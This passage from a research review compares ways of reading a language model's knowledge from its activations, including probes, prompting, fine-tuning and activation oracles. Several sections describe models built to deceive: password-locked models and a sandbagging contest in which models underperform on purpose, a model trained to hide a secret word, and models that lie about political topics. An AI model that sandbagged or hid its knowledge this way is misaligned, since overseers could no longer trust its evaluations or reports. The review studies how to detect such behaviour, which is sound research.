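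Farquhar and colleagues care that something in the model's weights leads to consistently successful predictions, and that people would like to access it, whatever it is called. That is enough for someone who wants correct answers, because a probe that corrects the model's mistakes gives them better ones. But someone who wants to know whether a model is lying also needs to know what it believes, because that is what distinguishes a lie from a mistake.

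## Do other ways of reading a model recover more?

Besides training a supervised probe, researchers can prompt the model, train it further, or train a second language model to answer questions about its activations. Some of these methods outperform the probe, but they need different data and computation, and some change the model.

| Readout | Training data | Extra computation | Changes the model? |
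|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Hundreds or thousands of labels | Almost none | No |
| Probability of an answer | None | None beyond running the model on that answer | No |
| Asking the model to check an answer | None, or a few examples in the prompt | Another run, longer if the model reasons first | No |
| Fine-tuning on solved examples | One to several hundred examples | Training the model | Yes |
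| Probe trained together with small weight updates | Thousands of labels | Training through most of the model | Yes, slightly |
| Language model that reads activations | About a million examples of mixed tasks | Training and running a second model | No |

### Knowledge that does not reach the output

A language model gives any answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models know facts that their output probabilities don't reveal. They define knowledge relative to a scoring method, meaning any rule that uses the model to score an answer. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate

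K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

This resembles AUROC but compares only answers to the same question. An external scoring method can use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method does.

One question in the study was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.01 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing, so its probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. When asked whether each answer was correct, Gemma gave replies that ranked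 five pairs correctly. A linear probe ranked all eight correctly. It scored "Volvo Buses" only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, both below the usual threshold of 0.5 for accepting an answer, but it scored every wrong answer lower.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on about 1,700 hard-to-guess questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the official answer if it was missing. A language model from another family then marked each answer right or wrong. They compared the probe with three external methods: the answer's probability, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it.

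The probe had the highest K for every model and every type of question. P(True) was always the best external method, and the probe's K was on average 40% higher (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, nearly all of which the model could already answer. They picked questions that the model answered correctly and used that answer as the positive example. For the negative example, they sampled with more randomness until the model gave a wrong answer to the same question. The usual approach is to collect the model's answers to all sorts of questions and label each one right or wrong. Most right answers would then come from questions the model knew, and most wrong ones from questions it didn't, so a probe could score well by detecting whether the subject was familiar. That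 wouldn't help it choose between "Volvo" and "BMW". The researchers didn't test whether the usual approach would have done worse.

The probe could have learned to measure probability instead of correctness, because the positive example in training was always the model's preferred answer and the negative one was usually less likely. But on 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the official answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A stricter count, which required that no correct answer appeared in any wording and that the official one had a probability below 1%, still gave 7.2%. A probe that measured only probability would have ranked these answers near the bottom. The probe is also unlikely to have ranked them first by luck, because the samples for a question about a spouse contained roughly 200 different answers on average.

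Gekhman and colleagues did not look for the best possible internal method because, to show that hidden knowledge exists, "demonstrating it with a single internal function is sufficient". The probe's K is therefore a lower limit on internal knowledge as they define it, and there are signs that the true value is much higher. When the probe chose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, but a perfect judge would have reached 44.3% with the same samples. Some of the correct samples were probably lucky guesses, and others may reflect knowledge that the probe missed.

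The true gap may be smaller than 40%. The paper defines hidden knowledge as the difference between the best internal method and the best external one, but it tests only a few external methods, and a better prompt would shrink the gap. The probe also learned from labelled questions, while the external methods had none. It didn't need that many labels, since halving its training set hardly changed its performance. Still, a fairer comparison would have included some solved examples in the prompt for P(True).

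### Asking the model, with or without reasoning

The size of a probe's advantage depends heavily on the method it is compared with. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that choosing answers with a direction calculated from just fifty labelled examples was up to 32 percentage points more accurate on factual benchmarks than choosing them by their probability. Answer probability is a weak baseline, since P(True) outperformed it in all of Gekhman and colleagues' tests.

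A model's output probabilities are sometimes more informative than a probe. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect names, dates and citations that a model had made up. They compared these probes with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which requires no labels. On short trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B, entropy had an AUROC of 0.938 and the linear probe 0.918. On the 70B version, the probe had 0.948 and entropy 0.842. The probe also did much better than entropy on long responses from both models. Entropy is probably less informative in long texts because it can be high when there are many ways to phrase the same fact.

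Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, compared probes with a language model that could reason before it answered. They built nine tasks, most of which involve a model's written reasoning. One task is to predict whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, answered from the text, while the probes used the activations. Probes and other simple trained classifiers beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. GPT-5.2 did as well or better on several of the rest.

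These results are weaker evidence about activations than they seem. One of the simple classifiers, which used only word frequencies in the text, also beat GPT-5.2 on average. Training on hundreds of examples of the exact task may therefore have mattered more than access to activations. GPT-5.2 also had a strong bias on the stopping task, sometimes answering "yes" for every example. The main score was the share of positive cases found multiplied by the share of negative cases found, so answering "yes" every time scored zero.

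This bias is common when researchers ask models yes-no questions. In Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's experiments, for example, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct called too many statements false. Such a bias can lower accuracy so much that a model's answers look uninformative even if the model ranks the statements well, so AUROC is the fairer measure.

Engels, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on the nine tasks, recommends a language model over a probe for most classification. The exceptions include cases where cost matters, because a probe is extremely cheap to run, and some safety problems such as deception. Lie-detection tests by Cooney and colleagues suggest that a language model is the better choice for deception too, although the tests gave it an advantage by letting it read the written reasoning.

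Reasoning also changes the activations that a probe reads. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) used prompts that asked for no reasoning, a one-sentence explanation or a long one, and trained probes to predict whether the answer was correct. Probe scores were generally lowest with the short explanation, although it didn't make the answers less accurate. Long reasoning partly restored the scores. A different prompt may therefore raise or lower a supervised probe's score without any change in the model's weights.

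### Training the model to show what it can do

Asking is unreliable if a model has learned to hide an ability. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a particular task, may bring the ability out. Testing this requires models with hidden abilities of known size. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write good code when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate the poor code of a much smaller model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good code without the password.

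For tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, training on a single correct solution often restored most of the hidden ability, and training on 512 was not much better than training on four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a long answer is more informative and harder to memorise. The correct choice among four options carries at most 2 bits of information, whereas a whole program shows the model in detail what kind of answer to give.

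One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been in the weights. The argument weakens as the number of examples grows, because several hundred may teach the model something new.

The ceiling in this experiment was the locked model's own score with the password. Unlike a supervised probe's score, this is a level the model can certainly reach. Fine-tuning came close to it on every task except explaining errors in code, where a large gap remained even after training on high-quality explanations. The gap closed when the explanations came from the model whose skill had been locked in. So supervised training on correct answers can fall short of a known ability when those answers are hard for the model to imitate.

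*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) repeated the idea as a contest in which one team trained models to underperform on purpose and another tried to identify them. Again, training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored full performance, while prompting was unreliable. But training also improved some models that hadn't been made to underperform, so improvement doesn't prove that a model was underperforming on purpose.

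Fine-tuning can also serve the probe directly. Besides their ordinary linear probes, Obeso and colleagues trained some together with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a way to make small changes to a model's weights. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices and W itself stays fixed. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the thin side of B and A is 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The updates changed the layers below the probe so that made-up details became easier for it to detect. The training set contained about 25,000 responses, in which Claude had used web search to check each name, date or citation. AUROC rose on every test:

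| Test data | Linear probe, 8B | With LoRA, 8B | Linear probe, 70B | With LoRA, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual responses | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical responses | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Maths solutions | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On the long factual responses, the 70B detector with LoRA caught 72% of the made-up details at a false-alarm rate of 10%, compared with 65% for the linear probe. LoRA changes the model's weights, so it can also change what the model writes, which would be awkward for a detector meant to observe it. Obeso and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changes in the model's output. The output then stayed almost the same, and the 8B detector still reached 0.890 on the long factual responses.

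It is less clear that these detectors read the model's own knowledge of its errors. Obeso and colleagues also ran each detector on responses that other models had written, and its AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's responses. The detector has no access to the activations of the model that wrote the text, so most of its score must come from assessing the text using the knowledge of the model it is attached to. Labelling errors also limit the score that any detector could get. In a test with planted errors, the labelling process missed about 19% of them and wrongly flagged about 16% of the unchanged details.

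### Language models that read activations

A probe predicts only the property it was trained to predict. LatentQA trains a language model, the reader model, to answer questions about activations in ordinary English. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers run the target model on a prompt that gives it some trait, such as a goal or a persona, and save its activations. Another language model writes questions and answers about the trait. The reader model is then trained to give those answers from the activations and the questions.

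Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a much wider mix of tasks. An activation oracle is usually a copy of the target model with LoRA updates. Its prompt contains the question and some placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder the researchers add one of the target model's activation vectors after the oracle's second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here v is the vector from the target model, h is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. Dividing by ‖v‖ keeps the direction of v but discards its length, so the oracle can't use any information in that length.

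The training set had about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the tokens whose activations it received. Another 336,000 were yes-no questions from seven datasets, including Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements. The remaining 64,000 were about the instructions the target model had received. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 GPU-hours, on a slightly faster chip, for a 70-billion-parameter one.

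The oracles did well on problems for which nobody could have trained an ordinary probe. In one, a version of Gemma had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. A probe would need labelled examples of each possible word. The oracle received activations from a short conversation and the question "What is the secret word in this text?" It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

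Oracles have no clear advantage over supervised probes when both are tested on the same task. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data, supplied activations from five layers instead of one, and injected them more strongly. These changes raised the average score on the paper's own tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The researchers also trained oracles specifically on tasks from Ivanova and colleagues, and these oracles matched linear probes quite consistently but never significantly beat them.

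*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports a larger difference. When asked whether Qwen3-32B had changed its answer to please the user, an oracle had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.77 for a probe. But the probe was scored on its own training data, so 0.77 may be much too high. Bauer and colleagues also think the oracle's result was too low. On a similar task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 because it nearly always answered "No", but its AUROC was 0.83. This bias toward "No" can't fully explain the earlier 0.55 to 0.60, which was already an AUROC.

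### Does the reader already know the answer?

An oracle is itself a language model, so it may answer correctly from what it learned in training rather than from the activations. Jakkli and colleagues found this with Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive topics, where the oracle's answers were comparable or better when it received no activations. The oracle came from a model in the same family and had already learned the facts that the target was hiding.

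An oracle can also recover the text around the activations and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. Its training encourages this, since more than half of the training examples require it to produce nearby words. Jakkli and colleagues tested for text inversion using problems with and without a necessary fact. They ran the target model on both versions of each problem and gave the oracle activations from stretches of text that were identical in both. If the oracle could detect the target's confusion, it should have reported missing information more often for the incomplete problems, but it gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases.

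To rule out both shortcuts, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced a test with invented people. Researchers train a model on facts about these people, such as a favourite food, then give the reader the model's activations from a prompt that contains only a name. The prompt doesn't include the answer, and the reader has never learned it. According to Karvonen and colleagues, earlier LatentQA readers did not do significantly better than chance. Their own oracles recovered some of the information, answering correctly about 14% of the time with open models, up from about 5% without training. But the models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked directly.

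Other evidence also suggests that oracles read more than the text. When Jakkli and colleagues nudged a model's activations very slightly towards the idea of pirates, the oracle detected the change, although a language model that read the output found nothing unusual. Bauer and colleagues tried a stricter control by training a similar model that received the preceding text instead of the activations. This model did about as well as the oracle in one early run, but they were too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence.

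An oracle's failure to report information is no better as evidence that the information is missing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words. When the oracle was built on a model that had learned to hide a word, it rarely recovered that word. It seems to have inherited the model's tendency to hide the word along with its weights. Wrong answers are also hard to spot. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) notes that an oracle's reply gives no indication of its confidence. Asking several times helps. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. That left 19% of the cases, but 94% of those answers were right, compared with 47% without the filter.

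### Any decoder, or the model's knowledge?

Obeso and colleagues' results show that the linear probe's score is not a ceiling for every decoder of the same activations. On long factual responses from the 70B model, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.867, and the detector with LoRA reached 0.905. LoRA changes the activations that the detector reads, but the detector's output at each token depends only on the text up to that point, and for texts of ordinary length the original activations identify that text. A decoder could therefore recover the text from the original activations, run the modified model on it and return the same outputs, which would also give an AUROC of 0.905. The same argument applies to entropy on the trivia questions.

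This decoder is impractical, and much of its score could come from the language model inside it. The oracles are a more practical test because they receive the original activations and can compute complicated functions of them. They did not beat linear probes on narrow tasks, which suggests that linear probes are hard to improve on there, at least with current training methods.

The trivia result is also the clearest evidence that a supervised probe is not a ceiling on the model's knowledge. The entropy of the model's own predictions, which requires no labels, separated right answers from wrong ones better than the supervised probe did. The invented people show another way a probe can miss knowledge. A fact can stay in the weights until a question calls for it, so it may never be easy to read from the activations for a bare name. On Gekhman and colleagues' questions, however, the probe did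 better than the output, so neither the probe nor the output reveals everything the other does.

The best score from all possible methods wouldn't give a ceiling on knowledge either, because a method could look up the answers in an encyclopedia. Gekhman and colleagues exclude the obvious version of this by requiring that nobody fit the method to the facts being tested. A linear probe trained on other people's marriages meets that condition, but an activation oracle may not, since it was trained on much of the same text as the model it examines. Even with a suitable rule, the best score so far would remain a lower limit on the model's knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly argue that it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because an untried prompt might still bring it out.
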